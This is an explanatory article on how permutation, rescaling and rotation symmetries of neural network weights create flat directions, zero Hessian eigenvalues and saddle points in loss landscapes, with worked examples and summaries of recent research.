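# How permutation, rescaling and rotation symmetries of neural network weights create saddle points and flat directions

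## The three symmetries and the terms of a loss landscape

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Different weights can produce the same function. In many architectures, swapping two neurons in a middle layer, or doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out, leaves the output unchanged for every input. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a parameter space symmetry as an invertible transformation of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. It credits the reordering of neurons to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen.

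These symmetries affect training because they shape the loss surface. Some create directions in weight space along which the loss is constant. They also create points where the gradient is zero but nearby weights give a lower loss.

### The network and its loss

A network with two layers of weights and one row of m neurons between them is enough to show most of this:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

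The input x is a list of numbers. Hidden neuron i has a vector of incoming weights wᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ. It computes the dot product wᵢ·x, applies a fixed activation function σ, and multiplies the result by aᵢ. Two common choices of σ are ReLU, which is max(0, z), and tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. If σ(z) = z, the network is linear. The width m is the number of hidden neurons.

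The training loss L(θ), where θ is all the weights together, is the average of a cost c(f(x), y) over the training examples (x, y). In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) assume only that c is smooth in the prediction, never negative, and zero exactly when prediction and target agree. Squared error, (f(x) − y)², is the usual example. A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has six incoming and three outgoing weights, so its loss landscape is a surface over a nine-dimensional space.

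The weights enter L only through f. Any change of weights that leaves f alone therefore leaves L alone too, whatever the data.

### Critical points and their kinds

The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes small steps in the opposite direction, and gradient flow is its limit as the step size goes to zero. At a critical point the gradient is zero, so gradient descent started exactly there does not move.

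The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is used to tell one kind of critical point from another. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. A critical point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle point if some are positive and some negative. At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) plot an example in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, the function 5x² − y², whose Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and −2. Its graph is shaped like a mountain pass, rising along x and falling along y.

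Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, work through a function with both kinds of point,

½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y².

Its gradient is (x, y³ − y), which vanishes at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 3y² − 1. At (0, 1) and (0, −1) the entries are 1 and 2, so both points are minima. At the origin they are 1 and −1, so it is a strict saddle, meaning a critical point whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Gradient descent with small steps converges to the origin only from starting points on the x-axis. That line has zero area, so from a random start gradient descent avoids the origin with probability one.

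When the Hessian at a critical point has some zero eigenvalues and no negative ones, second derivatives do not determine whether the point is a saddle. The "monkey saddle" x³ − 3xy², which Dauphin and colleagues also draw, has a Hessian at the origin that is all zeros. Yet the function falls away from the origin in three directions (two for the monkey's legs and one for its tail) and rises in three others. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024) uses "non-strict saddle" for such a point, a saddle whose downward directions show up only in derivatives higher than the second.

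Dauphin and colleagues call a critical point degenerate if at least one Hessian eigenvalue is zero. A saddle is strict if at least one eigenvalue is negative, so a saddle can be both degenerate and strict. For example, x² − y², as a function of x, y and z, has curvatures 2, −2 and 0.

A flat direction is a direction of zero curvature, but the function may still change along it. At the monkey saddle the curvature is zero, yet the function changes over a finite distance. By contrast, the function (x² + y² − 1)² has a circular gutter, since it is zero on the unit circle and positive elsewhere. At the point (1, 0) its curvature is 8 across the gutter and 0 along it, and the function is constant all the way round. Continuous symmetries produce flat directions of this second type. Neither type is a plateau in the sense of Dauphin and colleagues, where eigenvalues are close to zero but not equal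 to it.

### Three changes that leave the function alone

Take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons, with w₁ = 1, a₁ = 3, w₂ = −2 and a₂ = 1. For x = 2 the first neuron contributes 3 · 2 = 6 and the second contributes nothing, so f(2) = 6. For x = −1 only the second neuron is active, and f(−1) = 2.

**Reordering.** Exchanging the two neurons gives w₁ = −2, a₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and a₂ = 3. The sum has the same two terms in the other order, so f is unchanged. This works for any activation function that all the neurons in the layer share. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must move together. Exchanging only the incoming weights reduces f(2) from 6 to 2.

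**Rescaling.** ReLU satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every positive c. Replace w by cw and a by a/c, and the neuron's contribution becomes

(a/c) σ(cw·x) = (a/c) c σ(w·x) = a σ(w·x).

In the example, c = 4 turns the first neuron's weights into w₁ = 4 and a₁ = 3/4, and f(2) = ¾ · 8 = 6 as before. Each neuron has its own c, so m neurons allow m independent rescalings. For a ReLU neuron c must be positive, since c = −1 gives f(2) = 0 in the example. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) describes c as "a real constant", but the group it defines includes only positive c. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) treats the general case σ(cz) = cᵖσ(z), where the outgoing weight must be divided by cᵖ instead. For the quadratic activation z², doubling w means dividing a by four.

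**Rotation.** Now let the layers be linear, and collect the weights into matrices, so that f(x) = W₂W₁x. Choose any invertible matrix G with as many rows and columns as there are hidden neurons, replace W₁ by GW₁ and replace W₂ by W₂G⁻¹. Then

W₂G⁻¹GW₁x = W₂W₁x.

With two hidden neurons, G has four free entries, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) lists four independent transformations of the weights. Two of them each stretch one hidden coordinate and shrink the matching weights in the other layer. The third is a hyperbolic rotation, built from cosh and sinh, and the fourth is an ordinary rotation by an angle t.

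All three symmetries come from inserting an invertible matrix G and its inverse between two layers. With an activation function σ there, this gives W₂G⁻¹σ(GW₁x), and G and G⁻¹ cancel only if σ(Gz) = Gσ(z). Permutation matrices meet this condition for any activation that is the same for every coordinate. Diagonal matrices with positive entries, which are the rescalings, also meet it for ReLU, and every invertible matrix meets it for the identity function.

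Weight decay, a common addition to the loss, also reduces the symmetry. It adds a small multiple λ of the sum of all squared weights, so a symmetry of the penalized loss must preserve that sum as well. Reordering neurons preserves it, but rescaling them does not. In the example, the first neuron's squared weights add up to 1 + 9 = 10 before rescaling and about 16.6 after. For linear layers, *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) shows that weight decay on both layers reduces the symmetries from all invertible matrices to the orthogonal ones, the rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths. Of Nguyen and Montúfar's four motions, only the ordinary rotation is left. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) gives the same reduction for deep linear networks, at each hidden layer separately.

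### Groups, orbits and stabilizers

A group is a collection of transformations that includes "do nothing", the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. The reorderings of three neurons form a group of 3! = 6 members, and the positive rescalings form an infinite group.

The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that the group's transformations can turn it into. Its stabilizer is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged. *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (Liu, 2026) uses the older name, isotropy group. For a finite group, the size of the orbit times the size of the stabilizer equals the size of the group. For example, three neurons can be reordered in six ways. If all three have different weights, the orbit has six points and the stabilizer contains only the transformation that does nothing. If two neurons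 are identical, exchanging them changes nothing, so the stabilizer has two members and the orbit has three points, one for each position of the neuron that differs. If all three are identical, the orbit is a single point.

Exchanging neurons 1 and 2 leaves a setting of the weights unchanged exactly when w₁ = w₂ and a₁ = a₂. The settings that meet these conditions form the fixed subspace of the exchange. In the nine-dimensional example above, the conditions amount to three equations, so this subspace has six dimensions.

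A neuron's stabilizer under rescaling strictly grows only when a and w are both zero, although Dong and Cheng list a = 0 or w = 0 as sufficient. If a = 0 but w is nonzero, rescaling by c = 2 still moves w to 2w, even though the neuron contributes nothing to the output.

In a network with several hidden layers, the neurons of each hidden layer can be reordered independently. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, count (n!)ᵈ⁻¹ equivalent orderings for d − 1 hidden layers of n neurons each. With two hidden layers of two neurons (n = 2, d = 3), exchanging the neurons of the first hidden layer swaps two rows of the first weight matrix and two columns of the second. Exchanging those of the second hidden layer swaps two rows of the second matrix and two columns of the third. Making neither exchange, either one, or both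 gives 2 · 2 = 4 weight settings with the same function. With three neurons per layer there are 6 · 6 = 36 such settings, and with ten there are about 13 trillion.

Brea and colleagues point out that the full count holds only if the neurons within each layer all differ. If two neurons in one of the layers of three are identical, the count falls from 36 to 18.

### Which components have which symmetry

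Most networks in use contain more than ReLU layers. Normalization layers standardize a neuron's input over a batch of examples or across a layer. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Attention, the core of the transformers behind current language models, runs several heads in parallel. In each head, query and key matrices produce scores that determine how much each position in a text draws on every other, and value and output matrices transform the information passed between positions. The table follows the survey by Zhao and colleagues, which checks the linear case by substitution, as above, and states the other symmetries without proof.

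| Component | Change that leaves the output the same | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| n neurons with a shared activation | Reorder them | Finite, n! orderings |
| Two linear layers, n neurons between | Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse | Continuous, n² dimensions |
| ReLU, Leaky ReLU | Multiply incoming weights by c > 0, divide outgoing by c | Continuous, one dimension per neuron |
| Tanh | Flip the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights | Finite, 2ⁿ sign patterns |
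| Batch normalization | Multiply incoming weights by c > 0, with no compensation | Continuous, one dimension per neuron |
| Softmax | Add the same vector to the incoming weights of every output | Continuous, one dimension per input |
| Query and key matrices, head dimension k | Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse in their product | Continuous, k² dimensions per head |
| Value and output matrices, head dimension k | The same, in their own product | Continuous, k² dimensions per head |
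| h attention heads | Reorder them | Finite, h! orderings |

The tanh entry follows from tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The softmax entry holds because adding k to every score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by eᵏ, which cancels. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product of one with the transpose of the other, so G and its inverse cancel as they do between linear layers.

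Details of an architecture can shrink these groups considerably. Many transformers use rotary position encoding, which places a position-dependent rotation between the query and key matrices. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that G must then commute with those rotations, which leaves only k of the k² dimensions of the symmetry, or 64 of 4,096 for a head of dimension 64. The value–output symmetry is unaffected. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) finds that those query heads need a common scale factor, so the symmetry is smaller but remains. The same paper excludes normalization layers from its main evidence because implementations add a small constant to avoid division by zero, which makes the scaling symmetry of these layers only approximate.

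The table is also incomplete. For tanh networks, results from the early 1990s show that, under known conditions, two networks compute the same function only if reordering neurons and flipping signs turns one into the other. ReLU networks have hidden symmetries beyond the listed ones. The survey gives the example of a single neuron ReLU(ax + b), where the settings (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1) both compute the zero function, but no rescaling turns one into the other. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) uses a learning procedure to search for symmetries and finds previously unknown ones. Some transformations also preserve the loss without preserving the function. For example, if a loss depends only on dot products between outputs, rotating all the outputs together leaves it unchanged.

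### Curves and copies

The last column of the table separates symmetries that affect the landscape very differently. For the earlier ReLU neuron with w = 1 and a = 3, varying c over the positive numbers moves the pair (w, a) along the hyperbola wa = 3 without changing the loss. At any critical point on this curve, the loss has zero curvature along the curve.

Reordering neurons gives no such curve, because the group of reorderings is discrete and, as Dong and Cheng note, contributes no tangent directions. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) makes the same distinction for attention, between permutations of heads and the invertible matrices inside them. A network can have both discrete and continuous symmetries. In the notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi offered a hunch that the equivalent weights would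 form many copies of one continuous set. For typical weights of a ReLU network, the symmetries in the table do give this structure, with m! copies of an m-dimensional sheet, though hidden symmetries can add more.

Weight decay can turn a continuous set of minima into a discrete one. The smallest linear autoencoder that Kunin, Bloom and colleagues study has a single weight in each of two layers. Without weight decay, its minima fill the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. With a squared input of 4 and weight decay of strength λ = 1, only two minima remain, at about (0.87, 0.87) and (−0.87, −0.87), and flipping the signs of both weights exchanges them.

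Şimşek and colleagues plot a loss in two variables that does not change when w₁ and w₂ trade places:

L = log(½((w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)²) + 1)

The loss is zero only where the weights sum to 3 and their product is 2, which happens at (1, 2) and (2, 1), so no path of zero loss joins the two minima. A saddle lies between them on the line w₁ = w₂, where exchanging the weights changes nothing. Setting the gradient to zero on that line gives w³ = 3, so both weights are about 1.44.

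## How rescaling and rotation create flat directions

Continuously rescaling or rotating a network's weights moves them along a curve in weight space on which the loss is constant. Differentiating the loss along this curve shows when the loss surface has zero curvature in the curve's direction.

### The zero-curvature identity

Write φ(α, θ) for the weights that result from applying a symmetry by an amount α to the weights θ, with φ(0, θ) = θ. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, φ turns (w, a) into (e^α w, e^−α a). The velocity of this motion at α = 0 is the symmetry direction v(θ), which for the neuron is (w, −a). Since the symmetry preserves the loss,

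L(φ(α, θ)) = L(θ) for every α and θ.

The right-hand side does not depend on α. Differentiating with respect to α and setting α = 0 gives

∇L(θ) · v(θ) = 0.

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the symmetry direction v at every point, so gradient flow never moves along v. Yang and Ziyin (2025) derive conservation laws from this equation in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*. For a single ReLU neuron, |w|² − a² stays constant under gradient flow because its rate of change is twice the dot product of the weights' velocity with (w, −a), which is zero.

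The equation ∇L · v = 0 holds for all θ, so it can be differentiated again, this time with respect to the weights:

H(θ) v(θ) + J(θ)ᵀ ∇L(θ) = 0.

H is the Hessian and J is the matrix of derivatives of v with respect to the weights. At a critical point the gradient is zero, so the second term disappears and Hv = 0. The vector v is therefore an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue zero. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, build on this identity and credit it to *Neural Mechanics*.

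Away from critical points the second term usually survives. Differentiating the loss twice along the symmetry curve gives the curvature in the direction v:

vᵀHv = −∇L · φ″,

where φ″ is the acceleration of the motion at α = 0. Most symmetry curves bend, so a straight step along v leaves the curve slightly, and where the gradient is nonzero this changes the loss. Kühn and Rosenow illustrate the effect with (x² + y² − 1)², the function with a circular gutter. At the point (x, 0) its curvature in the y direction is 4(x² − 1). This is 0 in the gutter at x = 1, but 12 at x = 2 and −3 at x = ½, although the function is constant on every circle around the origin.

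If the symmetry moves the weights in a straight line, v is the same everywhere, J is zero, and Hv = 0 holds at every point. The softmax symmetry does this by adding the same vector to the incoming weights of every output. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, applies it to networks with two outputs and h neurons in the last hidden layer, trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The Hessian of the loss has at least h + 1 zero eigenvalues wherever it exists, whatever the data.

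Constant loss along a curve does not always make the curve's direction an eigenvector of the Hessian H. Arjevani gives the example x² − y², which is zero along the whole line x = y. At the origin, the curvature along that line is zero, but the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, and neither eigenvector points along the line. But a symmetry maps critical points to critical points, so the gradient is zero everywhere on a symmetry curve through a critical point. The gradient's derivative along the curve's direction v is therefore also zero, which means Hv = 0.

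### Counting the directions

Dong and Cheng write out the directions of the N rescalings in a layer of N neurons. For ReLU, the direction for neuron i is the vector (wᵢ, −aᵢ), with zeros for all the other neurons. No two of these vectors are nonzero in the same position, so they are perpendicular. At a critical point where no neuron has all its weights at zero, the Hessian therefore has at least N zero eigenvalues.

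Between two linear layers there are more. Any N × N matrix A generates a symmetry that replaces W₁ by e^(αA)W₁ and W₂ by W₂e^(−αA), where e^(αA) is the matrix exponential. Its direction in weight space is (AW₁, −W₂A). The N² independent choices of A split into three groups:

- N diagonal matrices, which rescale one hidden coordinate each.
- N(N − 1)/2 antisymmetric matrices, which generate rotations. With two hidden neurons, the generator has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).
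- N(N − 1)/2 symmetric matrices with zeros on the diagonal, which generate hyperbolic rotations. With two hidden neurons, the generator has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

For N = 20 the counts are 20, 190 and 190, which add up to 400.

The dimension of an orbit is the dimension of the group minus the dimension of the stabilizer, the subgroup that leaves the weights unchanged. Arjevani shows that at a critical point the orbit supplies exactly that many independent zero-curvature directions. A ReLU neuron whose weights are all zero therefore supplies none, because rescaling leaves it unchanged. Symmetry also gives no flat directions at a point that the whole group leaves fixed, such as the origin of a linear network.

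Kühn and Rosenow calculate the number of function-preserving directions in a two-layer linear network of any widths, assuming full-rank weight matrices. The table applies their formulas to four shapes.

| Inputs, hidden neurons, outputs | Weights | Dimension of the group | Function-preserving directions | Other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 3 | 460 | 400 | 400 | 60 |
| 20, 10, 3 | 230 | 100 | 170 | 60 |
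| 2, 10, 1 | 30 | 100 | 28 | 2 |
| 20, 2, 20 | 80 | 4 | 4 | 76 |

In the first two rows, the function depends only on the 3 × 20 product W₂W₁, so only 60 directions change it. With 2 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 1 output, the group has 100 dimensions, more than the network's 30 weights. The stabilizer has dimension 72, which leaves 28 for the orbit. With 20 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, 70 flat directions lie beyond the orbit. They come from changes to W₁ that W₂ multiplies to zero. These changes preserve the function, but inserting a matrix and its inverse between the layers does not produce them. These directions matter in the measurements below.

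### The valley of ½(ab − 1)²

One linear neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b computes f(x) = abx. With a single training example x = 1, y = 1 and half the squared error as the cost, the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The rescaling (a, b) → (ca, b/c) keeps the product ab constant, and so also the loss ½(ab − 1)². The gradient, (ab − 1)(b, a), vanishes at the origin and along the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero. The Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a², and off-diagonal entries 2ab − 1. On the curve, the off-diagonal entries are 1, so the determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0 and the trace is a² + b². The Hessian's eigenvalues there are therefore 0, along the symmetry direction (a, −b), and a² + b², along the perpendicular direction (b, a), which points across the valley.

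From (1, 1), a step to (1.1, 0.9) changes the product to 0.99 and raises the loss to 0.00005. A step of the same length across the valley, to (1.1, 1.1), raises it to about 0.022, over 400 times as much. The first step raises the loss slightly because the step is straight and the valley floor is curved. This increase is proportional to the fourth power of the step length.

Every point on one branch of the valley gives the same function, but the walls get steeper away from the center. The curvature across the valley is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, ½) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Gradient descent becomes unstable near a minimum if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, so the limit is 1 at (1, 1) and about 0.02 at (10, 0.1). Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, which determines where it ends. From (2, 0), it ends near (2.06, 0.49), where ab = 1 and a² − b² is still 4.

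Off the valley floor, the loss has nonzero curvature in the symmetry direction. At (2, 1), for example, the loss has curvature −0.8 along the tangent to the hyperbola ab = 2, even though it equals ½ everywhere on that hyperbola. The point is not a saddle, because its gradient is not zero.

Every point on the curve ab = 1 is a global minimum, so the flat direction along the curve does not create a saddle. A saddle needs a direction in which the loss falls, and the loss is constant along a symmetry curve. The saddle of this loss is at the origin, where both weights are zero. Rescaling leaves them unchanged, and there is no flat direction.

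However, if one point on a symmetry curve is a saddle, so is every other point on it. For a linear symmetry with matrix G, the Hessians at θ and Gθ satisfy H(θ) = GᵀH(Gθ)G. By Sylvester's law of inertia, they therefore have the same number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. The sizes of the eigenvalues can change, as they do along ab = 1, but a strict saddle with a nonzero symmetry direction always lies on a curve of strict saddles.

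### How much of the near-zero spectrum symmetry explains

Hessians of trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. Exact rescaling symmetry accounts for very few of the small ones. A ReLU network with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons and 10 outputs has 410,880 weights, excluding biases, and 256 rescaling directions, or 0.06% as many.

Kühn and Rosenow propose that the rest are mostly left over from the larger symmetry of linear networks. In their account, ReLU breaks that symmetry weakly, so the flat directions of the linear network become directions of small curvature. The same effect in physics produces pseudo-Goldstone modes, low-energy motions that would require no energy if a symmetry were exact.

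They first test this on a two-layer network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, using an activation that leaves positive z unchanged and multiplies negative z by 1 − ε. The network is linear at ε = 0 and a ReLU network at ε = 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and a "teacher" network with the same architecture supplies the targets. Setting the weights equal to the teacher's gives a minimum with zero loss, where the Hessian can be calculated exactly.

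At ε = 0, 400 of the 460 eigenvalues are zero. As ε grows, the 20 that belong to rescaling directions stay exactly zero, and almost all of the other 380 grow in proportion to ε². The growth is quadratic because, at a zero-loss minimum with squared error, the curvature in a direction is proportional to the average squared rate at which the outputs change along it. For a symmetry direction of the linear network, this rate is zero at ε = 0. The activation departs from linearity by an amount proportional to ε, so the rate is proportional to ε and the curvature to ε². At ε = 0.1, these curvatures are about a hundredth of their ReLU values.

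Kühn and Rosenow show that if the eigenvectors drifted away from the old symmetry directions, this would add a correction proportional to ε⁴, and they find almost no such correction up to ε = 1. They also measure the share of each eigenvector's squared length that lies in the space of linear symmetry directions. This share is close to 1 for eigenvectors with small eigenvalues and close to 0 for most of those with large ones, compared with 0.87 for a random vector. The exceptions belong to three additional large eigenvalues, one per output, which arise because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the gradients of the network's outputs do not average to zero.

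The match is weaker in deeper networks. In a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, most eigenvalues depart from the ε² law before ε reaches 1, and the leading eigenvectors overlap by about 0.2 instead of nearly 0. The gap between large and small eigenvalues is still clear.

As a harder test, Kühn and Rosenow trained the 410,880-weight network described above on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. It reached a test accuracy of 53%, which is normal for a network without convolutions. Images vary much more in some directions than in others, and a weight change that acts only on a low-variance direction has low curvature even without a symmetry. To control for this, they rescaled the 100 directions of greatest variance, which carry 90% of the total, to equal variance and left the variance of the rest much smaller. A linear network with the same weights and a softmax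 output should then have 100 × 9 = 900 directions of high curvature, with a factor of 9 instead of 10 because of the softmax symmetry.

They could compute only the 5,000 largest of the 410,880 eigenvalues. Apart from nine outliers, the first 900 eigenvectors have almost no overlap with the linear network's flat directions, whereas a random vector's overlap would be 0.998. The 5,000 eigenvectors cover 95% of the 900-dimensional high-curvature space. The other 405,880 cover the remaining 5%, equivalent to 45 dimensions, so on average they lie almost entirely in the flat space. On images with their original variances, the coverage of the 5,000 eigenvectors falls to 88% and the sharp change at the 900th eigenvalue disappears.

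This is good evidence that the ReLU network inherits its flat directions from the linear network of the same shape, but weaker evidence about rotation and rescaling in particular. Only 32,768 of the 409,980 flat directions, or 8%, come from inserting invertible matrices between layers. Another 350,336 are changes to the first weight matrix that the later layers multiply to zero, because 128 hidden values feed only ten outputs. Low-variance inputs account for 26,748 more, and the softmax symmetry accounts for 128. Kühn and Rosenow count everything except the low-variance group as architectural symmetry, so their use of "symmetry" covers more than the rescalings and rotations of the previous section.

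### The case that weight symmetries fall short

Arjevani reaches the opposite conclusion about weight symmetries by analyzing a ReLU network with h inputs, two hidden layers of h neurons, one output, and a bias (an added constant) for every neuron. When all the weights and biases of the second hidden layer are positive, each of its neurons receives a positive input, because the first hidden layer never outputs a negative number. ReLU passes positive inputs on unchanged, so the output depends on the h² second-layer weights W₂ only through the h numbers in W₃W₂, where W₃ holds the output weights. While the second layer's weights and biases stay positive, any change to W₂ that W₃ multiplies to zero leaves the function unchanged, and there are h(h − 1) independent changes of that kind.

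This network has only 2h rescaling directions. Arjevani proves that at almost every point of the region the Hessian has at least h(h − 1) zero eigenvalues, whatever the data and the loss, even though most of these points are not critical. For h = 10, the network has 231 parameters and the Hessian has at least 90 zeros, but there are only 20 rescaling directions. At a set of global minima for a regression task with Gaussian inputs, the number of zeros rises to h(h + 2), or 120, and rescaling still explains only 20 of them. The number of zeros that rescaling doesn't explain grows on the order of h². Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation with a similar shape, removes these extra zeros because GELU is never exactly linear.

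Arjevani's second objection concerns repeated eigenvalues. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and two outputs can classify points from two Gaussian clusters optimally with many different weights. For most of these, no reordering or rescaling leaves the weights unchanged, so their stabilizer is trivial. Yet without the final-layer biases, the Hessian has 10 zero eigenvalues and three pairs of equal nonzero ones. The pairs result from the form of the network's derivatives together with symmetries of the data, such as being able to swap the two input coordinates. Adding the final-layer biases breaks this combined symmetry, and the Hessian then has 12 zero eigenvalues, one pair of equal nonzero ones and four single nonzero ones.

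Kühn and Rosenow, like Arjevani, find that exact rescaling accounts for far too few of the zero eigenvalues, and they too explain the spectrum by starting from a more symmetric configuration and then breaking the symmetry. Their extra flat directions also overlap with Arjevani's. Where the second layer of Arjevani's network is always active, it is linear, so inserting any invertible matrix close to the identity, together with its inverse, between W₂ and W₃ preserves the function. Kühn and Rosenow start from these same symmetries, and ReLU does not break them in this region. Arjevani does not count them as weight symmetries because they fail once a second-layer neuron switches off.

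The remaining disagreement is about how much a weight symmetry can predict. Kühn and Rosenow use the symmetry of linear networks to count the small eigenvalues, but this doesn't explain the clusters away from zero, which Arjevani derives from symmetries of the data. Arjevani's theorems are exact but cover particular regions of weight space and simple synthetic data. The CIFAR-10 experiment uses real images and ordinary training, and its result is approximate.

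### Flatness beyond the symmetry orbits

Other weight changes besides reordering, rescaling and rotation also preserve a network's output for every possible input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including changes that involve groups of neurons whose contributions cancel, or duplicate neurons that split one outgoing weight between them. The training loss depends only on the outputs for the training data, so weight changes that alter the output for other inputs can also leave the loss unchanged.

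Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, look for regions of weight space where a network's outputs on a fixed dataset stay constant or nearly constant along straight lines in many directions at once. A rescaling orbit does not qualify because it is curved, like the valley ab = 1.

ReLU neurons are inactive on some inputs, which provides much of the freedom to change weights without changing the network's outputs on the dataset. Suppose a neuron has 10 incoming weights and is active on only three inputs in the dataset. Changing its weights in any direction perpendicular to those three inputs leaves its output on them unchanged, and there are at least seven independent directions of this kind. On the other inputs, the neuron keeps outputting zero until the change is large enough to activate it.

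Lanzillotta and Hofmann trained ReLU networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. In three networks with hidden layers of 64 neurons, the subspaces they constructed cover 94.3–94.7% of the directions along which the outputs do not change to first order. Rescaling directions account for most of the rest, leaving 0.18–1.23% unexplained. In one example with 64 neurons per layer, the median distance the weights could move before the outputs changed noticeably was about 300 times larger along the flat directions than along random ones.

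These flat directions are constructed from a fixed dataset, but most remain flat on new data. In the standard network with 128 neurons per hidden layer, 93.8–99.0% of the flat directions that involve a single hidden layer were still flat after 10,000 unseen images were added to the 10,000 used in the analysis. The number of such directions in the second hidden layer rose from 6.7% of the layer's weight count at width 32 to 87.9% at width 256. At width 128, adding layers reduced this share from 79.9% with two hidden layers to zero with five. With GELU, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found only approximate flat directions of this type, which agrees with Arjevani's result for the same activation.

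Near the end of training, the constructed subspaces contain more than 99.9% of the Hessian's zero-eigenvalue space in the 64-neuron networks, if eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻¹⁴ in magnitude count as zero. This share falls as the threshold rises, so the construction accounts for the exact zeros better than for the wider band of small eigenvalues that Kühn and Rosenow set out to explain.

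## Why points left unchanged by a symmetry can be saddles

Symmetry creates saddles at weight settings that a transformation leaves unchanged, such as those with two identical neurons, and not through the flat directions described in the previous section. A setting with two identical neurons is a saddle when it has the lowest loss among nearby symmetric settings, but the loss is lower at some nearby settings where the two neurons differ.

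### The gradient at a symmetric point

Take two neurons in the same layer and collect each one's incoming and outgoing weights into a single vector, ϑ₁ and ϑ₂. Describe the pair by its average s = ½(ϑ₁ + ϑ₂) and half-difference d = ½(ϑ₁ − ϑ₂), so that ϑ₁ = s + d and ϑ₂ = s − d. Exchanging the neurons leaves s alone and turns d into −d. The exchange does not change the loss, so with all other weights held constant

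L(s, d) = L(s, −d).

The loss is therefore an even function of d, like d² or cos d, and a smooth even function has zero slope at d = 0. So where the two neurons are identical, the gradient has no component that would pull them apart, and it lies in the fixed subspace. This means that a critical point of the loss restricted to that subspace is also a critical point of the whole loss.

The same holds for any symmetry θ → gθ in which the matrix g preserves lengths. Differentiating L(gθ) = L(θ) gives ∇L(gθ) = g∇L(θ). If gθ = θ, then ∇L(θ) = g∇L(θ), so the gradient lies in the fixed subspace, the set of vectors that g leaves unchanged.

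This is the principle of symmetric criticality. In *The Principle of Symmetric Criticality*, Palais (1979) stated it as "critical symmetric points are symmetric critical points". Physicists had long used it without stating it, as Hermann Weyl did when deriving the Schwarzschild solution of Einstein's equations. Palais proved the principle for groups of length-preserving transformations and for all compact groups. Every finite group is compact, so the principle covers reorderings of neurons.

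The principle can fail for symmetries that do not preserve lengths. Palais gives the example of the shears (q, p) → (q + tp, p), which leave the function f(q, p) = p unchanged and fix every point of the line p = 0. Since f is constant on that line, every point of the line is critical for f restricted to it. But f has slope 1 in the p direction everywhere, so it has no critical points. Rescalings do not preserve lengths either, but the principle still holds for them wherever the gradient exists. They leave a neuron unchanged only if all its weights are zero, and there the gradient with respect to those weights must equal a rescaled copy of itself, so it is zero.

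### Two blocks in the Hessian

Because L(s, d) is even in d, its mixed second derivative with respect to s and d is odd in d, and so is zero at d = 0. The Hessian at a symmetric point therefore splits into one block for directions inside the fixed subspace and another for directions across it. In the nine-weight network with three neurons, if the first two neurons are identical, the inside block is 6 × 6 and the across block is 3 × 3. In general, the previous section's relation between the Hessians at θ and gθ becomes gᵀHg = H at any point that g leaves unchanged, as Arjevani notes.

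The eigenvalues of the Hessian are those of its two blocks combined. A minimum of the restricted loss is therefore a strict saddle of the whole loss if the across block has a negative eigenvalue, and a local minimum if all the eigenvalues in both blocks are positive. Palais illustrates the saddle case with x² − y², which does not change when y flips sign. Its minimum on the x-axis is at the origin, but in the plane the origin is a saddle.

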